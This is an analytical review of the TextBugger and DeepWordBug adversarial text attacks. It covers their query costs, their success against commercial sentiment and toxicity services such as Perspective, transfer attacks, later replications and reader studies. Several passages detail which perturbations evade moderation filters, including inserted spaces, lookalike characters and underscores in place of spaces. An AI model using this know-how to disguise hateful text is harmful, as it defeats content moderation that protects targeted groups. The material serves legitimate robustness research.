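Replacing words can also change the meaning. Li and colleagues chose GloVe because in word2vec, another public set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "worst" can be "better". They wrongly describe GloVe neighbours as guaranteed to be similar in meaning. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) list the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", which include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The list for "east" starts with "west". Such vectors reflect which words appear near each other, and opposites often appear in the same sentences.

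TextBugger makes this worse by keeping the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most. An antonym among the candidates has a good chance of being chosen because it changes what the review says. If the classifier then switched its label, it would be right, but the switch would still count as a successful attack.

Other replacements are merely odd. In toxic comments, TextBugger changed "hell" to "helled" and "sexual" to "sexual-intercourse". In one review it changed "no" to "No", which GloVe treats as a separate word. Capitalisation is about the least noticeable change an attacker could make, and Li and colleagues found that it was common in their results, both on their own models and on commercial services. They guess that this works because the classifiers store different vectors for the two forms of a word, or have only one form in the dictionary.

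### Which change won on which service

TextBugger keeps the most damaging change for each word, so its choices give some idea of how different services handle spelling. On film reviews, Li and colleagues found that inserted spaces were the most common choice against Microsoft Azure and Amazon, while substituted characters were the most common against IBM Watson and fastText, Facebook's text classifier. Deletions and replacement words were chosen less often than the other changes. On toxic comments, substituted characters were the most common choice against every service, and replacement words were the least common.

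TextBugger's explanation is that people often swap letters, drop letters or add spaces by accident, so a dictionary built from a huge amount of web text may already include the results. Hardly anyone types "terrib1e" by accident, so it is more likely to become an unknown token. Replacement words are seldom the best choice because few of them both keep the meaning and change the score a lot.

This explanation accounts well for Watson, fastText and the toxicity results. It doesn't account for Azure and Amazon, because a stray space is a common accident that the dictionary is supposed to cover. The space's success is even more surprising if the program really did insert spaces only in words of five letters or fewer. Perhaps those two services could recognise or correct a misspelled word but couldn't rejoin one split by a space. Testing this guess would require knowing how the services prepared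 their text.

The proportions also count only the misspelling chosen for each word. If a lookalike character lowers the confidence by 0.40 and a swap lowers it by 0.39, only the lookalike is counted, although either would have worked. Trying several misspellings wastes queries on a simple word-level model, where one typo is as good as another. It helps against a service whose treatment of typos the attacker doesn't know, which is usually the case with commercial services.

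### When the altered text counts as too different

After each change, the program compares the altered text with the original. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector, and measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors p and q:

similarity = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

Identical texts score 1. The attack fails as soon as the similarity drops to 0.8 or below. Li and colleagues chose this threshold to balance the quality of the altered texts against the strength of the attack. The check requires no queries, since the attacker can run the encoder on another machine.

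The program checks similarity before it checks the label, so a text that fools the classifier at a similarity of 0.79 counts as a failure. It doesn't then go back and try a change that keeps the text closer to the original. It also ignores similarity when choosing among the five candidates, so it may pick a change that ends the attack when the second-best one would have let it continue.

In the white-box tests, almost 90% of the altered film reviews kept a similarity of at least 0.9, so most successful attacks were well above the 0.8 threshold. But a long review easily stays similar, because changing three words out of 200 hardly moves its vector. Li and colleagues found that longer documents needed more changes but didn't lose similarity. The threshold therefore restricts the attack much more on a one-line comment than on a long review, where even replacing "expensive" with "inexpensive"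 might pass.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) suggests that 0.8 is lenient for replacement words. The researchers generated texts with synonyms at thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and asked people whether the meaning had survived. They chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that it had. They used a different encoder, so the two numbers aren't on the same scale. The result also has little bearing on misspellings, because a reader recognizes "terrib1e" as "terrible" at once, however an encoder scores it. The test that Li's group ran with human readers is better evidence for misspellings.

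### Counting the queries

An attack on a 120-word review of eight sentences might succeed after changing three words in one 15-word sentence. The program sends the full review once and each sentence once, which makes nine queries. Scoring the words of the chosen sentence takes 15 more. Trying five changes on each of the three words takes at most another 15, for a total of at most 39. The reply to each trial includes the label, so checking whether the attack has succeeded takes no extra queries. Scoring every word in the review, as DeepWordBug does with Replace-1, takes 121 queries.

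In general, for a text of s sentences, the cost is at most

1 + s + m + 5c

where m is the number of words in the sentences that the program attacks and c is the number of words it tries to change. The table applies this to several invented cases, all with 15-word sentences.

| Text and course of the attack | TextBugger, at most | Scoring every word |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words, one sentence, three words tried | 32 | 16 |
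| 120 words, one sentence attacked, three words tried | 39 | 121 |
| 240 words, one sentence attacked, three words tried | 47 | 241 |
| 1,200 words, one sentence attacked, three words tried | 111 | 1,201 |
| 120 words, all eight sentences attacked, three words tried in each | 249 | 121 |

For a single short sentence, TextBugger needs about twice as many queries as DeepWordBug. Ranking sentences doesn't help when there is only one, and TextBugger has to test possible changes as well as score all the words. Many insults and spam messages are this short. The extra queries let the attacker choose a change by testing it instead of picking one at random.

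Under this formula, the number of queries grows linearly with text length, though slowly. Li and colleagues call it "sub-linear to the text length", which strictly means that the number of queries per word shrinks towards zero as texts get longer. But each sentence needs its own query, and a text with twice as many words usually has about twice as many sentences. With 15-word sentences, the number of queries per word levels off at one fifteenth, even when the attack goes as well as possible.

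The claim would hold if the pieces got longer along with the text, but people writing long reviews don't write proportionally longer sentences. A program could instead split n words into about √n pieces of √n words each, score the pieces, and then score the words in the highest-scoring piece. That would take about 2√n queries, or 22 for the 120-word review.

The evidence for the claim is a set of timings, not a derivation. On documents of up to 200 words, the time per attack rose only slightly with length. In the favourable case, the formula also gives a small increase, from 35 queries at 60 words to about 44 at 200, because scoring one sentence and trying three words takes 30 queries whatever the document's length. Linear growth can therefore look nearly flat over so short a range.

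If the first sentence isn't enough, the advantage shrinks quickly. Once the program has to attack every sentence, it has scored every word after all, and it has also used queries to rank the sentences and try out changes. If it followed the published steps exactly, it would try five changes on each of the 120 words and use 729 queries, six times as many as DeepWordBug. The attack would almost certainly fail before then, because the similarity check would stop it.

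The results on commercial services suggest that such cases weren't typical. Against Amazon, the attack changed about three words in an average film review of 216 words, which could take as few as 45 queries. Against a service called TextProcessing, it changed about 19 words, enough to fill more than one sentence, and would need at least about 140 queries. Both estimates are below the 217 queries needed to score every word. They assume that the program tried only the words it changed, which the Jodie Foster example makes doubtful.

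### What other researchers measured

Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020), in *FastWordBug*, ran both attacks with DeepWordBug's four kinds of typo and counted the calls to the model. On film reviews, the sentence step saved few calls. TextBugger needed an average of 552 calls against a convolutional network, compared with 608 for DeepWordBug, and the two needed 570 and 571 against a recurrent network. On short news items, where the sentence step should save the least, TextBugger needed about 70 calls and DeepWordBug a little over 90.

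This is the reverse of what the formula predicts. One possible reason is that attacks on long reviews often had to go through many sentences, which takes more work. The totals are also far higher than ranking alone would require, so much of the work must happen elsewhere in their programs, and the comparison is weak evidence about ranking by itself. Ranking sentences first doesn't appear to weaken the attack. With the same limit of 10% of the words, TextBugger cut the convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews from 87% to 16.5%, while DeepWordBug cut it to 34%.

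Goodman and colleagues reduced the number of queries by keeping the sentence ranking and dropping the word scores. Their attack first uses 200 sample texts to identify which parts of speech tend to matter most, then picks words of those kinds without querying the model. Against the convolutional network, it needed 232 queries per film review and did slightly more damage than TextBugger.

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) avoid one weakness of TextBugger's sentence scores. They remove each sentence from the text and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, so the score reflects the sentence's effect on the whole document. They then replace words with synonyms. On film reviews, this scoring method cut the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, a compact language model,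 from 425 to 362, with almost the same success rate. It saved no queries against Llama 3. On news items averaging 43 words, it needed more queries than word-by-word scoring on all six models tested. The method can reduce only the queries spent on searching for important words, and these attacks used a large part of their queries to try out synonyms.

A truly sub-linear search can't rely on sentences. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) removes each half of a text in turn and continues with the half whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence more. Repeating this until one word is left takes about 2 log₂ n queries, or 14 for 120 words. In the paper's test on 1,000 film reviews, finding the first word took 17 queries on average, compared with 231 for deleting every word in turn. But in 583 of the reviews, the word that ordinary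 deletion ranked first wasn't among the first ten that BinarySelect found. If an attack needs most of the words, BinarySelect also takes nearly twice as many queries as scoring them all, because it has to query the larger pieces too.

TextAttack's version of TextBugger leaves out the sentence ranking and scores words across the whole text, so it doesn't get the efficiency gain that Li's group describe. It also ignores the word-length rules, never alters very common words such as "the", and tries up to five replacement words for each position, which raises the number of queries per changed word from five to nine or more. Its query counts and success rates therefore don't measure the attack in the 2018 paper.

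All of these methods depend on confidence scores, but TextBugger depends on them more than most because it uses them to sort the sentences, rank the words and choose among the changes. *TextDecepter* (2020) adapts the sentence step for attackers who can see only the label. It adds a sentence to a group of other sentences and checks whether the group's label changes. A sentence that changes the label by itself ranks above one that does so only in combination with others. The dependence on scores has become a more pressing problem since 2018. Guo, Zhong and colleagues, including the TextBugger author Shouling Ji, write in *LBA* (2026) that most real-world services don't return confidence scores at all.

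## TextBugger against commercial sentiment and toxicity services

In 2018, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger and DeepWordBug against public online services. TextBugger succeeded on every IMDB film review against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, and on 60% of comments against Perspective. It beat DeepWordBug on all 15 targets, but the two attacks followed different rules. When other researchers ran both against Perspective in 2025 and 2026, they found a much smaller gap between them.

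### Twelve ready-made services and three other targets

Ten of the targets were sentiment classifiers. Li and colleagues attacked each one with film reviews from both IMDB, where the reviews average 216 words, and Rotten Tomatoes, where the texts are sentences and snippets averaging 32 words. The other five targets were toxicity classifiers, which they attacked with comments from Wikipedia discussions, averaging 55 words. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released these comments for a machine-learning contest on the site Kaggle.

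Three of the 15 targets weren't ready-made services, although Li and colleagues describe them all as real-world online applications in their conference slides. Two were versions of fastText, software that anyone can run on their own computer. Facebook had trained the sentiment version on Amazon product reviews, and Li and colleagues trained the toxicity version on 80% of the Kaggle comments. They also used those comments to train the third, IBM's Natural Language Classifier, a service that builds a classifier from a customer's own examples. It is separate from IBM Watson, the ready-made sentiment service in the same tests.

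The table shows the results on IMDB reviews, with the average time per review. DeepWordBug always changed 10% of the words, so the last column is for TextBugger only.

| Sentiment target | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug success | Seconds | TextBugger success | Seconds | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.3% | 68.1% | 43.98 | 100% | 4.61 | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 182.08 | 100% | 23.01 | 5.7% |
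| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 266.69 | 70.1% | 33.47 | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 690.59 | 97.1% | 99.28 | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 888.95 | 94.3% | 134.03 | 4.1% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 812.82 | 92.0% | 129.02 | 2.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 674.21 | 90.0% | 44.96 | 1.4% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 303.04 | 97.2% | 59.42 | 8.9% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 585.72 | 65.7% | 117.13 | 6.1% |
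| fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 0.14 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 5.0% |

On the short Rotten Tomatoes texts, TextBugger's success rate against the nine services ranged from 87% (Google) to 99% (Watson), and DeepWordBug's from 38% to 77%. The toxicity classifiers were harder to fool:

| Toxicity target | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug success | Seconds | TextBugger success | Seconds | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
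| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 400.20 | 60.1% | 102.71 | 5.6% |
| IBM classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 75.36 | 61.8% | 21.53 | 7.0% |
| fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 0.05 | 58.2% | 0.03 | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 148.67 | 82.1% | 23.20 | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 229.35 | 68.4% | 37.06 | 32.0% |

The results don't include the number of texts attacked. They almost certainly came from a sample, because at 889 seconds per review, running DeepWordBug on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would have taken more than eight months on TheySay alone, unless many attacks ran at once. Without the sample size, readers can't tell how much the rates might vary by chance. A 100% success rate is much weaker evidence if it comes from 50 reviews than if it comes from 1,000.

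TextBugger's success rate varied little with review length, up to 200 words, on the three services Li and colleagues examined (Google, Watson and Azure). On Google and Watson, though, the attack lowered the classifier's confidence less on long reviews than on short ones. Attacks that failed to change the label usually still moved the score in the attacker's favour. That shift alone could help an attacker on a site where moderators read the comments with the highest toxicity scores first.

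### Different rules for the two attacks

DeepWordBug put random typos in the tenth of the words it ranked highest, or about 22 words in an average IMDB review. TextBugger had no fixed number of words to change and stopped as soon as the label changed. It could also test several changes to each word, including replacing it with another word.

These differences could have a large effect. On TheySay, DeepWordBug altered about 22 words per review and succeeded 9.5% of the time, while TextBugger altered about nine and succeeded 94.3% of the time. If TheySay had turned every misspelling into the same unknown token, 22 typos in high-ranking words should have succeeded more often. Perhaps the service corrected or recognised many ordinary typos, so testing several changes helped a lot. Stopping early may also have helped, since Yuan and colleagues found that some of DeepWordBug's later typos push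 the score back towards the original label.

Goodman and colleagues compared the two attacks under more equal rules, giving both the same kinds of typo and the same 10% limit. In relative terms, TextBugger lowered a network's accuracy on film reviews by 81% and DeepWordBug by 61%, a lead of 20 points. TextBugger's average lead on IMDB reviews in the 2018 test was 38 points. The targets differ, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that TextBugger is stronger and that the 2018 test's unequal rules exaggerated its advantage. Replacement words probably contributed little to that advantage, since TextBugger seldom chose them.

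The test also can't show that TextBugger needs fewer changes, which Li and colleagues present as one of its strengths, because the 10% for DeepWordBug was set in advance. If DeepWordBug had stopped as soon as the label changed, it would probably have changed far fewer words, as Yuan and colleagues' version did.

The paper reports one case in which TextBugger changed far more words than DeepWordBug, but the figure may be a misprint. On Aylien's toxicity detector, TextBugger is reported to have changed 32% of the words, about 18 in an average comment, compared with between 4% and 7% on the other four toxicity targets. Yet it took only 16% as long as DeepWordBug, the same proportion as on ParallelDots, where it changed about two words. Trying out changes for 18 words should have taken far longer, so a figure of 3.2% would fit the time much better.

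### Why the seconds say little about queries

TextBugger was faster on every target, usually by two to ten times. The paper attributes this to TextBugger's efficient design, but the test measured running time, not the number of queries, and the times don't match the attack's published steps.

TextBugger changed about four words per IMDB review, which should take about 50 queries: one for the full review, 14 for the sentences, 15 for the words in one sentence and 20 for trying out changes. If DeepWordBug sent 217 queries for an average review, one for each word and one for the full text, its 267 seconds on Google come to 1.23 seconds per query. At that speed, TextBugger could send only 27 queries in the 33 seconds it took. The table repeats this calculation for four other services, assuming that TextBugger tried out changes only on the words it ended up changing.

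| Service | Seconds per query, from DeepWordBug's time | Queries that fit into TextBugger's time | Queries that its published steps need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.20 | 23 | about 45 |
| Google | 1.23 | 27 | about 50 |
| Azure | 0.84 | 27 | about 90 |
| Watson | 3.18 | 31 | about 140 |
| TextProcessing | 1.40 | 43 | about 140 |

TextBugger's time is too short on all five services. If DeepWordBug used its Combined Score, which takes about two queries per word, the numbers in the third column would double, which would be enough for Amazon and Google but not for the other three. Perhaps the program sent several trial changes at once, or the services answered faster on some days than on others.

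The running times on short texts are also hard to reconcile with the query counts. For a 32-word sentence, DeepWordBug needs 33 queries, and TextBugger needs up to 44 if it tries to change two words. Yet TextBugger was faster on all ten targets, when the extra queries should have made it slower. On Google, for example, it took 14 seconds and DeepWordBug took 35.

At least one of the times looks wrong. On Amazon, DeepWordBug took 39.62 seconds for a short text and 43.98 seconds for a review nearly seven times as long. The paper also lists the same 43.98 seconds for DeepWordBug on Azure's short texts, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place.

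These times do show that TextBugger was practical, since the average attack on a long review took a little over two minutes on the slowest service. They don't show how many queries it saved, which matters more to an attacker who pays per query or has a daily limit.

### Altering the text on a different model first

Transferring attacks from other models can avoid nearly all of these queries. Li and colleagues trained three classifiers of their own: a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up the evidence from each word), a convolutional network and a recurrent network. They used the white-box version of TextBugger to alter each text until it fooled one of these models, then sent it to the services, using a single query per text.

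The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three locally trained models. The last column shows how often the service mislabelled ordinary texts from the same collection.

| Service | Texts | Success of transferred texts | Errors on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 19.0–25.1% | 24.7% |
| Azure | IMDB | 24.8–31.4% | 10.4% |
| Google | IMDB | 15.1–27.4% | 14.7% |
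| Watson | IMDB | 14.5–27.3% | 10.4% |
| Amazon | Rotten Tomatoes | 18.7–29.8% | 26.1% |
| Azure | Rotten Tomatoes | 17.7–39.5% | 32.5% |
| Google | Rotten Tomatoes | 21.0–31.3% | 23.3% |
| Watson | Rotten Tomatoes | 21.9–25.3% | 16.0% |
| Perspective | Kaggle | 23.1–38.1% | 1.3% |
| ParallelDots | Kaggle | 28.1–54.3% | 27.6% |
| Aylien | Kaggle | 31.4–52.6% | 25.5% |

A service's usual error rate matters because a text that it would have mislabelled anyway may count as a successful transfer. Amazon got about 25% of ordinary IMDB reviews wrong and no more than about 25% of the transferred ones, so the edits may have had little or no effect. Unless Li and colleagues first removed the texts that each service got wrong, the transfer rates for most of the sentiment services are too high. But they may have started with fairly easy texts that their own model classified correctly, in which case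 the usual error rate overstates how much the transfer rates are inflated.

Perspective gives the clearest evidence that the attacks transfer. It mislabelled only 1.3% of ordinary comments but between 23% and 38% of the transferred texts, so nearly all of those errors must come from the edits. TextBugger's success rate was much higher, at 60%, when it queried Perspective directly.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) at Tel Aviv University extended transfer in *White-to-Black*. They ran HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to find the most damaging character to change, against their own toxicity classifier and recorded each change. They then trained a second network to predict, from a sentence alone, which character HotFlip would change and what it would put there. This "distilled" attack needs no gradients and makes its changes at least 19 times faster than the versions of HotFlip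 that produce attacks of similar quality.

The researchers used the attack to alter 136 toxic sentences until their own classifier no longer labelled them toxic, then sent the altered sentences to Perspective. For 42% of the sentences, Perspective's score fell from above 0.7, which the researchers counted as toxic, to a level they counted as uncertain or non-toxic. The attack changed an average of five characters per sentence. In one example, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22.

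The 42% depends on a generous definition of success. The average score fell from 0.9 to only 0.67, just below the paper's limit for "toxic". A site that removed everything above 0.5 would still have caught many of these sentences, so the result is not clearly better than TextBugger's transfer rates.

An attacker who can query the service in advance can train a copy of it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, had Perspective label about 5,800 texts and trained a small language model to imitate its answers. They attacked two such copies with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and 38% and 47% of the altered texts then fooled Perspective. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated this on the same texts, and about 40% of the attacks succeeded with each copy. These rates are higher than most of the transfer rates from 2018, but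 the texts and the kind of edit also differ.

### How Perspective changed after 2018

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. According to a footnote in their paper, the companies replied that they would fix the problems in the next version.

Perspective did improve in at least one respect. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, found that it now gave high toxicity scores to the misspelled phrases that Hosseini and colleagues had published in 2017. The paper's references suggest that the work dates from about spring 2019, not 2025. Perspective was still vulnerable to new misspellings. Kahu and Ahuja took 20,705 tweets, most of which Perspective rated as toxic, and ranked the words in each by deleting them one at a time. They then swapped two letters near the middle of the two highest-ranking words, skipping words of fewer than four letters. This moved 31%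 of all the tweets out of the "toxic" range, which they defined as scores above 0.66.

They first tried to get all the word scores from a single query. Perspective could return a separate score for each sentence in a text, so they put a full stop after every word ("The. Quick. Brown."). But the word with the highest score often wasn't the one that looked most toxic to them. A word's score in isolation may not reflect what the word contributes to a sentence, and TextBugger's sentence scores have a similar weakness.

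Other changes worked better than typos. Replacing letters in three words with lookalikes from other alphabets moved 57% of the tweets out of the toxic range. Replacing every space with an underscore moved 79%, without ranking any words. Kahu and Ahuja suspect that Perspective split text at spaces and so treated the whole tweet as one unfamiliar word.

Perspective was then reportedly a convolutional network that used GloVe word vectors. Its developers had trained it on more than 100,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. This may explain why it classified 98.7% of the Wikipedia comments in the 2018 test correctly before the attack, since some of them may have been in its training data.

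Jigsaw later built a model without a fixed dictionary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that reads text as a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position, the network learns how much weight to give each block of one to four bytes. A misspelled word therefore never becomes an unknown token, although its pieces may still be rare in the training data.

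To test the model on disguised spellings, Lees and colleagues randomly replaced letters in English comments with symbols that people can still read, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and deleted some vowels. They raised the share of affected letters from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. On clean text, the new model did about as well as the existing Perspective model and two models that use subword tokenizers. At every other level it did better than all three, but all four got worse as more letters were altered.

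Extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced helped further. It fully restored the new model's performance, to 86.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A multilingual Google model with a subword tokenizer reached 84.5, about two points below its score on clean text.

This result is encouraging, but the test doesn't measure resistance to DeepWordBug or TextBugger. Those attacks use the classifier's scores to find the few words that most affect its decision, while this test damaged letters throughout the text. Lees and colleagues say they didn't intend it as a realistic sample of attacks.

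Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages, including Arabic and Chinese. It kept English and the other languages that Perspective already supported on their existing models and planned to move them later, so the new model didn't immediately protect English users.

### Perspective in 2025 and 2026

DeepWordBug and TextBugger still worked on Perspective in the latest tests. Shen and colleagues had six language models write hateful texts about various groups and selected 120 that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open-source classifier all flagged. They ran both attacks on these texts. Becker and colleagues repeated the test on the same texts, a fresh sample from the same collection, and texts from a new collection. They also tested omni-moderation, a newer version of OpenAI's service.

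| Service and texts | DeepWordBug success | Queries | Seconds | TextBugger success | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, Shen and colleagues | 78.2% | 126 | 14.5 | 84.9% | 194 | 22.3 |
| Perspective, same texts | 77.3% | 120 | 120.2 | 86.6% | 183 | 183.0 |
| Perspective, fresh sample | 71.7% | 111 | 110.6 | 76.7% | 171 | 169.5 |
| Perspective, new collection | 79.2% | 139 | 140.2 | 89.2% | 193 | 194.1 |
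| OpenAI, older version, Shen and colleagues | 72.8% | 100 | 30.9 | 83.3% | 137 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI, newer version, same texts | 71.1% | 106 | 170.8 | 77.2% | 185 | 190.5 |
| OpenAI, newer version, fresh sample | 66.7% | 94 | 68.1 | 78.3% | 138 | 118.8 |

TextBugger's lead on Perspective is now 5 to 10 points, down from 27 in 2018. On the fresh sample, the 5-point lead is only six texts out of 120, so it could easily be chance. But TextBugger has the higher success rate in every row, which suggests that it is somewhat stronger.

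In these tests, TextBugger also needed about 50% more queries than DeepWordBug on Perspective and took correspondingly longer. This is what one would expect for a short text from the published steps, but it is the opposite of the 2018 timings. The new tests may not show which attack is more efficient on long reviews, partly because library versions of TextBugger can leave out the sentence step, as TextAttack's does.

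The times in the table are also a poor measure of an attack, because they depend on the service's rate limit. DeepWordBug took 14.5 seconds per text in one test and 120 in the other, with almost the same number of queries. Becker's group used free access to Perspective, which allowed one query per second, so the time in seconds equals the number of queries. Shen's group must have had a higher limit.

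The success rates are higher than in 2018, but this doesn't show that Perspective got worse. The texts came from language models instead of Wikipedia users, and DeepWordBug changed about 14% of the words instead of 10%. For an attack to count as successful, Shen and colleagues required the Perspective score to fall below 0.356, while Gil and colleagues required only a fall from above 0.7 to 0.7 or less. The lower threshold makes it harder for an attack to succeed, so it can't explain the higher rates.

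Some of the successes would be of little use to an attacker because the changes also made the text less hateful. Shen's group checked a sample of altered texts aimed at Perspective and judged 76% of DeepWordBug's and 85% of TextBugger's to be as hateful as the originals. In most of the others, the attack had changed the word for the targeted group too much.

We also can't tell from these results whether the byte-level model helps against the attacks, because neither group identifies the model that scored its English texts. Becker and colleagues say it is unclear whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the earlier test. OpenAI's newer version was slightly harder to fool than the old one, but DeepWordBug still succeeded on at least two thirds of the texts.

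Nobody will be able to repeat the tests on Perspective after it closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company stopped taking requests for access in February and isn't helping customers move to another service. IBM has also retired the Natural Language Classifier. The tests by Shen's and Becker's groups didn't include any of the sentiment services, so the 100% success rates for Amazon and Azure apply only to the versions running in 2018.

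## The TextBugger reader study and later tests of readability

An altered text is useful to an attacker only if people can still read it. Readability involves three separate questions: whether readers can recover the original meaning, whether they give the text the same label, and whether they notice the change. A reader who sees "terrib1e" in a film review knows the word is "terrible" and still calls the review negative, but may well notice the digit. If an attack changes "expensive" to "inexpensive" in a long complaint about a hotel, few readers will notice and most will still call the review negative, but the change reverses the claim about the price.

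### The reading experiment behind DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues didn't test DeepWordBug's texts on readers. They accept that people may notice the typos, but argue that a text with the same meaning should get the same label, so a classifier that changes the label has still made a mistake. Their argument depends on whether readers can still understand the misspelled text, and their evidence is a reading experiment in which people read about 11% more slowly.

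In *Raeding wrods with jubmled letetrs*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of thirty students as they read 80 sentences. The researchers had swapped letters in about 40% of the words, choosing longer words that carry meaning and leaving words like "the" unchanged.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | |
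| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said there were a few words they didn't understand.

The 11% comes from the easiest kind of swap. DeepWordBug picks a random place in the word, so it can also move the first and last letters. Its main results use random substitutions instead of swaps, and these are much harder to read. Rayner and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which reading time tripled when dissimilar letters replaced those inside a word ("prkylem") and quadrupled when they replaced those at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered too. With similar-looking letters inside the word ("pncblem"), reading time doubled but comprehension did not suffer.

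Most of these examples replace two letters, while DeepWordBug usually replaces one, so its typos probably hinder readers less. But its budget of 30 edits covers about 74% of the words in an average AG's News text, nearly twice the share in the 2006 experiment, so 11% is almost certainly too low for those texts. Longer texts, with typos in a smaller share of their words, may be much easier to read. The reading experiments support TextBugger more, because it leaves first and last letters alone and often substitutes lookalikes.

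None of this shows whether people notice the typos. People are quite often unaware of such misspellings, according to a page on the website of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge about the internet hoax that made jumbled words famous.

### TextBugger's texts and 297 paid workers

Li and colleagues did test their texts on readers. They took 500 original and 500 altered texts from the IMDB reviews and the Kaggle comments and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier, half of them in white-box attacks and half in black-box ones. The workers labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious or inappropriate. No worker could label more than 20 texts, and the plan was to collect three answers per text. In total,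 297 workers gave 3,177 valid answers. (The paper's wording could also mean 500 of each kind from each collection, but 3,177 answers is about right for 1,000 texts and far too few for 2,000.)

TextBugger's changes hardly affected how people labelled these texts. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. With this many answers, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points, and a true drop of much more than two points is unlikely. Almost all the mistakes in both groups were on a few ambiguous texts.

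The study provides weaker evidence on the first question, because a two-way label is a coarse test of meaning. Someone who guesses gets half the answers right. A reader can skip three misspelled words in a 216-word review and still see that the reviewer hated the film, so the workers might have done almost as well if the attack had deleted those words. A short comment is a better test when its only toxic word is the misspelled one, since the reader must recognise that word to give the right label. But the paper doesn't report the comments separately from the reviews. Asking readers to write down the original word, or to answer a question about the text, would have tested comprehension more directly. Shen and colleagues came closer to this when they later checked whether altered texts were still as hateful.

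### What the workers noticed

The workers marked 30.1% of TextBugger's changes, compared with 38.0% of the spelling and grammar mistakes already in the texts. Li and colleagues conclude that the changes are inconspicuous. The comparison with existing mistakes is sensible, because workers in a hurry will miss errors of both kinds.

These percentages are for single errors, however, and an altered text contains many more errors than an original. TextBugger's changes made up 65.5% of all the errors in the sample, although only half of the texts were altered. If the existing mistakes were spread evenly over the two halves, every 100 errors break down like this:

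| | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes already there | 17 | 17 |
| Changes by TextBugger | 0 | 66 |
| Errors that workers marked | 7 | 26 |

By this estimate, workers marked about four times as many errors in the altered texts as in the originals. They missed most of the changes but would still have found an altered text unusually sloppy. That could matter in an email supposedly from a bank, though it may not on a site full of careless writing.

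Inserted spaces were the easiest changes to find, followed by lookalike characters. Almost all the lookalikes that workers found were zeros in place of the letter "o", and they seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". Replacement words were the hardest to find.

TextBugger chooses changes without regard to how the word will look, and the ones it used most often against the services, inserted spaces and lookalike characters, were also the most visible. An attacker could rule out spaces and zeros to make the changes harder to notice, but this would probably lower the success rate. The 30.1% of changes that readers noticed is also an average over a particular mix, half of it from attacks on the researchers' own models. Readers may notice a larger share in attacks on a service where spaces work best.

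### What the automatic measures miss

Testing texts on people is slow, so most papers measure the damage automatically. Li and colleagues used four measures. Two of them, edit distance and word overlap, compare the texts as written. Word overlap (the Jaccard coefficient) is the number of different words that the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

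where A and B are the sets of words in the two texts. The other two measures compare vectors: one is the straight-line distance between word vectors, and the other is the sentence similarity that TextBugger also uses as its stopping rule.

Neither of the first two measures takes account of meaning, as three invented changes to "This film was not bad" show:

| Altered sentence | Edit distance | Word overlap | Effect on a reader |
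|---|---|---|---|
| This film was nto bad | 2 | 0.67 | Same meaning, visible typo |
| This film was now bad | 1 | 0.67 | Opposite meaning |
| This movie was not bad | 5 | 0.67 | Same meaning, nothing to notice |

The change that reverses the meaning has the smallest edit distance, and word overlap is the same for all three.

In the white-box tests on film reviews, almost 80% of the altered texts were within 25 edits of the original for two of the three models. On toxic comments, almost 80% were within 20 edits for all three. Twenty edits are a lot for these comments, which average only 55 words. In the black-box tests, TextBugger's texts were closer to the originals than DeepWordBug's on every measure. Li and colleagues say this is because DeepWordBug picks its typos at random and so needs more of them. But only TextBugger could stop once the label flipped, so the difference is largely due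 to how the test was set up.

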